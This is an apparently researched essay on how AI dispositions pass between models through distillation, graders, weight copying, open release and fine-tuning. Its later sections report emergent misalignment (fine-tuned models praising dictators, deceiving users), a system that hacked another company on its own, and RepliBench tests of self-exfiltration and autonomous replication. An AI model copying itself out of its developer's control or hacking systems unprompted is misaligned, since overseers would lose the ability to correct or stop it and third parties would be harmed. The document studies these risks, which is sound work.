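Generated text can pass on skills, opinions and tone if the examples display them. The developer can read, delete or rewrite the examples. The Fable 5 card, for example, mentions removing duplicates and sorting the data with classifiers.

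Training on another model's text leaves measurable traces. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to identify the teacher when an earlier version of the student is available for comparison. For each candidate teacher, the method takes samples of its writing and measures roughly this:

score = log(probability the later version gives the text) − log(probability the earlier version gives it)

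The most likely teacher is the one whose writing has consistently gained the most. But a student does not become a copy of its teacher. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that text from distilled models, and even from small adaptations of one base model, still has features that help tell the models apart.

An old model can also influence a new one without supplying any text. In reinforcement learning, the new model writes several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader is an older model that gives longer answers higher scores, the new model will probably learn to write long answers. If the developer notices this, it can correct it by changing the scoring instructions.

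Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a grader could pass on a preference that had nothing to do with the task. Their students were two small open-weight models, which wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The grader was a copy of the same model that the researchers had made to prefer one animal, for instance by telling it that it loved elephants. The student wrote eight lists at a time and never saw the grader's instructions or any writing by it. The training software converted each score into:

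advantage = (score − average score of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight

Training made lists with a positive advantage more likely and lists with a negative advantage less likely. The student could therefore pick up the grader's preference only if the lists the grader favoured were ones that a student fonder of elephants would write. With syllables, the link seems to depend partly on spelling, because graders favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name.

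Kim and Choi ran each experiment in pairs that differed only in which animal the grader preferred. They tried 48 combinations of student, grader, type of list and pair of animals, and discarded two because the lists were unusable. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference clearly moved towards the grader's. When they removed the difference between the two graders' scores, the effect disappeared.

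The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 percent. In several of the successful combinations, the student's choice of animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer when the grader came from a different model family. But when they replaced the graders that favored an animal with ones that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these traits appeared in the students' answers.

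The fourth channel is public text about the older model. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes how researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known models, dropped any that named a model or company, and fine-tuned other developers' models on the rest. They then asked each fine-tuned model who it was. The open model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude 52.8 percent of the time after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8 percent after training on human answers to the same questions.

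The fine-tuning data did not contain the name, so the model must already have linked Claude's name to its writing style. This link probably came from pre-training text. ChatGPT appears 62.8 million times in OLMo-3's corpus, which also names a wider range of models than earlier corpora, one of which already contained a conversation with Claude. Two further results support this explanation. The students often named older, more widely discussed models instead of their actual teachers. When the researchers rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in caveman English, the effect almost vanished in two of the three models tested, which suggests that it depended on Sonnet 4's style in those two.

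A developer can remove mentions of other models from its pre-training text, or train the finished model to give its own name. The post-trained models in the study generally shifted less, though a few shifted a lot. Models that adopted another model's name also picked up few of its other traits. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that often called itself Claude still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China, while Claude called its status contested. The study ran each setup only once and used 22 identity questions, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

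### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filtering works best when an unwanted trait is visible in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through data in which they are not visible, an effect they called subliminal learning. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Vo and colleagues extended the effect over ten generations in an experiment where a preference for owls passed through lists of numbers.

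van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment and added new traits. They took a model and instructed it to love a particular animal, actor or politician. This teacher then continued 30,000 lists of numbers. The researchers discarded anything that was not a properly formatted list, kept 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. They trained a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher that had received no such instruction. Finally, they asked both students about their favourites.

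In one of the largest effects, a Qwen student whose teacher favored Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish one teacher's lists of numbers from the control's, and it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Other results were weaker or reversed. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves transmitted the preferences less well than numbers did. Training could also disrupt the student's behavior more generally. The Qwen students trained for animal preferences gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, compared with 99 percent for the controls.

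The student in these experiments starts as a copy of the teacher's base model. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when student and teacher share a base model.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Let w be the base model's weights, and suppose that a small change d gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are w + d. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by roughly J × d, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that starts at w and takes one small step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by:

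step = (a small positive number) × Jᵀ × J × d

The overlap between this step and d is proportional to |J × d|², which is never negative. The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's or stay where they are, whatever the prompt is about, and the student may acquire the trait as a result. If the student had started from different weights, it would differ from the teacher in many other ways, and there would be no particular reason to expect a step towards the teacher's output to follow d.

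This argument covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes many. It also assumes that the trait came from a change in the weights, so it applies to a model instructed to love owls only if the instruction alters the model's outputs much as a small change in weights would.

Transmission does not always require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites 2026 work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text transmitted positive sentiment toward New York City, Catholicism and Stalin to models from other families. This may be because ordinary sentences contain associations that most models share, while lists of numbers do not.

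It is less clear whether commercial training produces subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. A model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at the most effective size of this set, but was weaker when the set was much smaller or larger. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, subliminal learning disappeared.

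The effect also depended on the instructions placed before the user's question. Students at that best size named wolves 50.4 percent of the time with the default instructions from their training, and 12.9 percent without them. Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is too fragile to transmit behaviour reliably. The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues doesn't answer this objection, because it used LoRA too. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but they fine-tuned it through a commercial service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose.

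This kind of inheritance can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student's preference sometimes increased more for a related colour than for the teacher's favourite. A developer who checked only for the teacher's known preference could miss what the student had learned.

Most defences have a similar weakness, in that they require the developer to know which trait is being passed on. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points this out for preventive methods such as adding the instruction that produced the trait to the student's training examples. The student then tends to associate the trait with that instruction and not show it otherwise. Choosing a teacher from another model family doesn't require knowing the trait and would probably block many hidden traits, but the developer could no longer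 use its own older model as a teacher.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial example, in which ChatGPT began to overuse an odd metaphor. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. OpenAI found the increase while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users, but left it alone because it did not look alarming. With GPT-5.4, references to these creatures became much more common.

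The source was "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in the settings. It produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had rewarded playful answers to train this personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problems.

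During training, mentions of the creatures also rose in answers written without the Nerdy personality's instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward encourages a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and fine-tuning on these answers makes the model more likely to write about goblins again.

GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of both, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

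The quirk plainly continued from one version to the next, but the cause is less clear. It may have come from older model outputs in the fine-tuning data, and the same faulty reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether GPT-5.5 started from its predecessor's weights. Two versions can resemble each other because one was trained on the other's outputs or because the same company trained both in the same way.

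OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid those words. The instruction hides the habit but leaves the disposition in the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

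The mentions of goblins spread without anyone choosing them. Some users may have enjoyed them, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they made the answers more useful or earned the company more money. They came with a style that OpenAI wanted and lasted until someone found the cause. A less noticeable habit might have lasted longer.

### When a rival does the distilling

Developers also distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says leading laboratories routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. The developer controls both teacher and student, so it can filter the teacher's outputs, test the student against the teacher, and earn money from both.

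A rival can distill any model whose answers it can obtain. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

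Governments soon became involved in the dispute. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April a US House committee advanced a bill to identify and sanction those responsible for distillation campaigns, and that the White House issued a memorandum a day later. In September the NSA published an advisory with the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models.

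China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones.

The US and Chinese governments disagree mainly about whether distilling American models was legitimate and how much it mattered. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents shows that the practice has spread from universities into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict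 the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed.

What the students acquired matters more for the study of dispositions. The campaigns Anthropic describes targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic expects the resulting models to lack its safeguards, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar warning from the White House. This is plausible, since a student trained only on successful answers to coding problems has few chances to learn when to refuse. Some safeguards also lie outside the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable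 5 has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A rival model trained on Fable 5's answers would not acquire the protections themselves.

Rivals can also change a disposition as they copy it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude replace politically sensitive questions with ones that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. Kim and Choi's results suggest that Claude's hidden preferences would not easily have passed to an unrelated model through its scores, but the standards it openly applied could still have shaped DeepSeek's model.

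*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* looked for Claude's dispositions in two of these models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on July 17, 2026, but in none of 10 runs three days later, which suggests Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers. Apart from the name, Kimi had little that was distinctively Claude's. In tests that offered a reward for lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88 percent of its answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11 percent for Kimi. Kimi hardly ever lied in these tests, but neither did Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so Kimi's honesty could have come from any of several sources.

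Without instructions, Z.AI's GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to only 17 percent of questions about subjects sensitive in China. When the researchers told it that it was Claude, the figure rose to 85 percent. It also began to overuse some of Claude's characteristic phrases, writing "I appreciate" in 61 percent of its answers, compared with 1 percent of Claude's. Telling GLM that its developer was a Western laboratory also produced mostly uncensored answers, so the name may have worked partly as a clue about which country's rules applied. GLM could have learned this exaggerated style from distilled answers or from public text about Claude, and the tests can't show which.

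American developers have some control over what passes to their rivals. They can block suspicious accounts, and the September advisory suggests secretly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Vertical for whom?

If a company trains a new model from its own older one, transmission is vertical in the descent sense. If a rival distills the model, transmission is only partly vertical, because the student's weights usually descend from the rival's own base model while the distilled traits come from the teacher. Similarly, a bacterium inherits its chromosome from its parent cell but may receive a plasmid from an unrelated cell. In the cultural sense, distillation by a rival is oblique transmission, because the student learns from an older model that is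 not its parent.

The symbiosis sense requires a host, and the answer changes with the host.

| Host | A developer trains its own successor | A rival distils the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person or family that uses the AI | Horizontal at most, because users get the new version from the company and not from their parents | Horizontal, because the traits reach the rival's users |
| A firm that deploys the AI | Horizontal at most, because the firm gets the new version from its supplier | Horizontal, because the traits reach the rival's business customers |
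| The developer | No transmission to a new host if the company simply continues; vertical if the successor goes to something that counts as the company's offspring | Horizontal, because the traits reach an unrelated developer |
| Humanity as a whole | No transmission to a new host | No transmission to a new host |

In-house succession can be vertical in the symbiosis sense only if the developer counts as a host that reproduces. A company that replaces one model with the next has usually continued as the same company, without reproducing.

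Distillation by a rival is easier to classify if developers are the hosts. The transmission is then horizontal, because a trait passes from one company to another that is not its offspring, and the first company does not have to succeed or even consent. Anthropic may have collected fees for some of the disputed exchanges, since it reports that accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods. But it earns nothing when a rival sells the student model, and it may lose customers to that model.

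### Users, revenue and the developer's choice

A disposition survives in-house succession only if the developer can build a successor and the successor keeps the disposition. Building a successor depends largely on money. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, says that commercial success allows Anthropic to do research on frontier models. Whether the successor keeps the disposition depends on what the developer rewards, filters and tests for.

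Whether any single habit survives usually depends more on whether a successor would keep it than on how much the habit raises the chance of there being a successor. Suppose an AI tutor makes children check their own work, which pleases parents and raises the chance that the company can afford a successor from 90 to 91 percent. If the developer likes the habit, the successor has an 80 percent chance of keeping it, so the habit's overall chance of surviving is 0.91 × 0.8, or about 73 percent. If the developer finds the habit annoying and trains against it, the chance of keeping it might fall to 10 percent and the overall chance to about 9 percent, even though the children benefit equally in both cases.

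User benefit can influence the developer's choice, for instance if the developer rewards its models for how much children learn. Revenue limits how far a developer can ignore its customers, but it is a poor guide to any one habit, because customers buy the whole product. The goblins were under even weaker control, because for several months no one at OpenAI knew what was producing them.

When a rival distils a model, the rival's preferences replace the original developer's in selecting what is passed on. MiniMax quickly switched to Anthropic's newest model, which suggests that it was looking for capability, and dispositions could spread simply because a capable model had them. A copied habit may also persist because it helps the rival's users, though they may want different things from the people whose feedback shaped the original model.

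A trait is also less likely to disappear if two companies' models have it. Suppose each company has a 10 percent chance of closing, independently of the other. A trait found only in the first company's models then has a 10 percent chance of disappearing through closure. Once the second company has copied the trait, that chance falls to 1 percent. The second company can store the teacher model's answers and train on them again, even if the teacher is no longer available.

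## Copying, releasing and fine-tuning weights

Copying a model's weights passes on all the dispositions stored in them, whereas distillation passes on only some of the model's dispositions. The developer may keep the copies on its own machines or release them to anyone who wants one, and whoever holds a copy may then change it.

### Copies that a developer runs

A company that serves a popular model adjusts the number of copies it runs to match demand. If one copy can handle 20 conversations at a time and 100,000 people are chatting at the busiest hour, the company needs 5,000 copies. At night, with 10,000 people chatting, it needs only 500 and can use the other machines for something else. No copy is assigned to a particular user, and two messages from the same person may go to different machines.

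If the developer is the host, this looks like growth, since 5,000 copies on one company's machines still have only one host.

If the users are the hosts, each new sign-up is horizontal transmission, but it does not always require a new copy of the model. If a thousand people join and chat only at quiet hours, the model gains a thousand hosts without the company needing more copies at its busiest times. It is therefore clearer to count transmission by who takes up the model and to treat extra copies as growth.

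Since the copies are identical, none can multiply faster than the others by being less helpful. Different models compete when a company decides which ones to offer or a customer decides which company to pay.

The number of copies a company runs depends on how much people use the assistant, and more use does not always benefit them. If an assistant ends every answer with another question and conversations last twice as long, about 200,000 people will be chatting at the busiest hour and the company will need 10,000 copies, though the users may be no better off. A company that charges by the message would welcome the extra traffic, while one that charges a flat monthly fee would have to pay for the machines and might train the assistant to stop asking.

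### Retired models and stored weights

A developer can shut down every copy it runs with a single decision. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, arguing that the older model's tone and emotional responsiveness made it valuable for everyday tasks and personal support. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13.

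The base version of GPT-4o remained available to developers who built their own software on it. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) reports that fans considered it a poor substitute for a more talkative, text-only version, which OpenAI planned to withdraw from developers the following Monday. The name "GPT-4o" thus covered more than one model.

The protests showed that some users were strongly attached to the model. Free Press Journal cites Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week in August when the model first went offline. Over 33 percent of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 percent talked about it as a companion. The posts were about losing the model, so they don't show how ordinary users felt.

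Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. Small also mentions several wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI that refer to GPT-4o. Users' attachment to a model is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the model was good for them.

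Some users tried to build replacements for GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They could imitate the model's manner but not run its weights, because OpenAI had never released them.

A company can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it publicly releases, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a small and low-cost step. Running the models is more expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

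A stored model resembles the infectious form of *Parachlamydia*, which survives outside an amoeba but cannot multiply there. Unlike the bacterium, which can enter a new amoeba without help, stored weights do nothing until someone loads them onto a machine. While a model is in storage, it neither helps nor harms anyone, and no user's success or failure affects how many copies are in use. But its lineage can resume later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

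*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic kept it available partly because it was interesting to study and partly because many users loved its character, which the company describes as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. The company has not promised to keep other retired models available.

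Opus 3's dispositions therefore helped keep it in use. GPT-4o's admirers got their model kept in ChatGPT for only about six more months. The developer made the decision in both cases, although users could ask for a model to be kept.

### Open weights

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer make that decision for everyone. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of its largest model, which has a trillion parameters, or individual weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company first trained the model for three more weeks, which improved its scores in coding and cyber defence. On December 1, Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work. Customers can run Ergo on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data.

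Customers can use Ergo through Amazon's cloud service or download its weights from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). If Amazon withdrew Ergo from its service, the downloaded copies would still work.

In the symbiosis sense, downloading a model is horizontal transmission, much like the squid's uptake of bacteria from seawater. Someone new can take the model whether or not its earlier users did well.

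Recalling a released model would require every holder to delete it. Even if 1,000 holders each independently had a 99 percent chance of deleting it within ten years, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Most surviving copies might sit unused on old disks, but the model could still outlive its developer. By contrast, Anthropic has promised to store its models only for as long as the company exists.

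The developer also loses the ability to correct the copies. When OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 wrote too much about goblins, it could add an instruction to its own coding tool. If Mistral finds a similar habit in Large 4, it can publish a better version, but any old copies that people keep will still have the habit.

Fine-tuning could weaken a released model's safety training. In Mistral's tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate the company measured among open models. That rate applies to the weights as released, and fine-tuning by someone else could lower it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that mirrored copies of models altered in this way remain available even after the original upload is gone.

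#### How far the models spread

By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* that more than 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Constellation Research quotes a summer count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate, the total would reach about 175,000 after four more months, which is consistent with the later count. Alibaba claimed a much higher figure in August, more than 300,000 derivatives, along with more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026).

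Downloads are an imperfect count of hosts, since one company's software may download the same model many times and another company may serve thousands of people from a single download. Downloads are also concentrated in a small share of models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, summarises a Hugging Face report covering the first seven months of 2026. The report found that 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million models at the time, so that 1.5 percent is about 44,000 models.

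A model's size limits who can run it. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. Anyone may download Mistral Large 4, but few people own machines that can run it. Companies with suitable machines can adapt such models and serve them to others, and they do so across national borders. Most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in those seven months were adapted or converted versions of Chinese models.

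The concentration of downloads suggests that people choose carefully, or at least choose the same models as one another. This could work like partner choice and favor useful models. But downloaders can select only for what they can see. Mistral and Amazon both promote their models mainly with scores for coding and similar work, and a user may learn how a model responds to a lonely teenager or a dishonest request only after installing it.

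### What derivatives keep

Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg mapped the family trees of models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. The original has eighteen direct children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to fit on smaller machines. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

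The researchers then measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, Hugging Face's short record of each model's licence, languages, task and other details. Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, two models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, since two siblings would each differ from the parent in their own way. The researchers conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. A small calculation shows how frequent they must be. Let each child change a given trait with probability m, always to the same new value. The chances of a match are then:

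child and parent: 1 − m

two siblings: (1 − m)² + m²

The second is larger only if m is greater than one half. Licences changed in 15 percent of the 320,065 parent–child pairs, and tasks changed in 23 percent. If these rates were the same in every family, neither trait could explain the pattern. The pattern must come from traits that most children change, or from families in which nearly all the children make the same change. Record-keeping may explain part of it, because a fine-tuned model's metadata usually names its parent, so siblings share an entry that the parent lacks.

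Some of the changes weaken the developer's influence. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement. Yet when the licence changed between parent and child, it most often became one of two permissive licences without these terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

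Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. On average, a parent's model card, the page describing the model's purpose and risks, is about twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Shorter cards give the next user less information, which makes partner choice harder in later generations.

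All these traits are labels that people attach to models, not dispositions, and the trees include only relationships that uploaders recorded. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked ancestry information, and proposed a way to work out descent from the weights.

### Narrow training and broad changes

Studies of fine-tuning give more direct evidence about dispositions. Fine-tuning a model can change much more than the behaviour shown in the new examples.

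In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a broader set of 48 chosen in advance, so the 20 percent figure probably overstates how often an ordinary user would have seen it.

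The researchers also trained a model on the same faulty code but presented it as material for a security course, and this model showed little of the broad misalignment. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and the apparent reason for writing it also mattered.

One explanation is that the model infers from its training examples what kind of person wrote them. Code that secretly exposes its user to attack suggests a malicious author, so the model starts to write as such a person would on every subject. Another explanation is that some of the weight changes that help the model produce insecure code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

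*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these explanations by looking for a persona in the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. One can describe this activity at a given moment as a long list of numbers, h, and a persona as one or more directions in the space of such lists. To remove a direction u of length 1, researchers replace h with:

h − (h · u)u

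This subtracts only the part of the activity that points along u. When the researchers removed the persona this way throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added the persona to a model without the harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4 percent of its answers became misaligned. But when they removed the same directions from the weight adjustments instead of the activity, the rate was still 26.6 percent.

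The last result counts against the by-product explanation, at least for these directions, because if that explanation were correct, blocking the adjustments should have helped. The experiment suggests that the harmful persona was already in the parent and that fine-tuning brought it out. A derivative can therefore inherit a disposition that its parent rarely showed.

Good dispositions can also survive without showing in a model's behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data until it became broadly misaligned. The researchers had already found a direction in the original model's activity that corresponded to honesty, and they used it to steer the fine-tuned model with two variants of activation steering.

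| Model | Misaligned answers (%) | Average alignment score | Honesty test (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuned, first steering method | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned, second steering method | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6 |

The direction taken from the parent still worked in the child and made it more honest on this test than the parent had been, though at least a fifth of the answers remained misaligned. Fine-tuning had changed the model's behavior without destroying the part of its internal activity associated with honesty.

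The parent also influences where a derivative goes wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used it to partly predict how well aligned the answers to the same questions would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

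An overall rate of misalignment gives only a rough idea of what fine-tuning has changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares each fine-tuned model with its parent on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and uses models fine-tuned on harmless data as controls. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. One might mostly deceive its users, for example, while another mostly gives dangerous advice.

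These results don't show that fine-tuning usually makes a model worse, because the researchers chose harmful data on purpose. The security-course version shows that even insecure code can be fairly safe to train on. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for one task is likely to test it on that task, and may upload it without knowing what else has changed.

### A new branch and a stranger's download

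A bakery chain might download Ergo and fine-tune it on its sales records to predict how much bread each shop will sell each day. The chain might later open a shop in another town and install the tuned model there. Meanwhile, strangers around the world might download the original Ergo from Hugging Face.

The new shop exists only because the old ones earned enough to pay for it. If the bakery keeps its tuned model private, its changes can reach a new shop only when the chain expands. If better forecasts raise the number of new shops in a year from 10 to 12, the tuned version reaches 20 percent more new shops. But if 10,000 strangers download the original that same year, the two extra shops raise the number of new places running some form of Ergo only from 10,010 to 10,012, or by 0.02 percent. The bakery's success therefore greatly affects the spread of its own changes but has little effect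 on the spread of the model it started from.

This is as close as ordinary fine-tuning comes to vertical transmission, though a new branch may be growth of the same company rather than its offspring. An independent firm founded with the bakery's model, as in Rainey's account of firms that copy themselves, would fit better. Transmission would be less vertical if the bakery uploaded the tuned model for anyone to use, or if someone copied it without permission.

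The line of descent may also be short, because the bakery will probably want to switch when Amazon or another developer releases a better model. It would then have to fine-tune the new model on its sales records. Over many years, the bakery might pass its records on to each new shop but replace the weights every year or two.

Even while the tuned model lasts, the bakery's success favours only those dispositions that affect the business. A model that wasted flour would make new shops less likely. But if the fine-tuning had also made the model give reckless medical advice, the staff might never ask it a medical question, and the chain would then install that disposition in each new shop along with the forecasting ability.

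## Self-exfiltration and copies that support themselves

In the routes described so far, people decide whether to copy a model's weights. In self-exfiltration, the developer would not make that decision and might not know about the copy.

### What counts as self-exfiltration

Self-exfiltration requires a model to copy itself to a place where its developer can't control the copy. When a company loads a model onto more of its own machines, the copying is authorised, even if an AI agent carries it out. When a hacker or a dishonest employee takes the weights, that is theft. If a thief orders a model to send its own weights somewhere, this is also better classed as theft, since a person chose the destination and controls the copy.

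An open-weight model has nothing to exfiltrate, because anyone can already download its weights, but it could still spread to machines whose owners never agreed to run it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "autonomous replication" for the wider ability of an AI system to create copies of itself, spread them across computers and adapt to obstacles without human help. Self-exfiltration is at most one step in this process, because the copied weights still have to run somewhere.

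An AI system can also act outside human control without copying itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes a July incident in which a system trained to look for security flaws hacked another company on its own. Such an attack counts as self-exfiltration only if the system also transfers its own weights out.

### What tests have found

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. The five models it tested could do many of the tasks involved but did not yet pose a credible threat.

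Scores then rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute thought success in the real world unlikely, because a model would have to complete harder versions of these simplified tasks in sequence without anyone noticing. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues likewise judged that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods.

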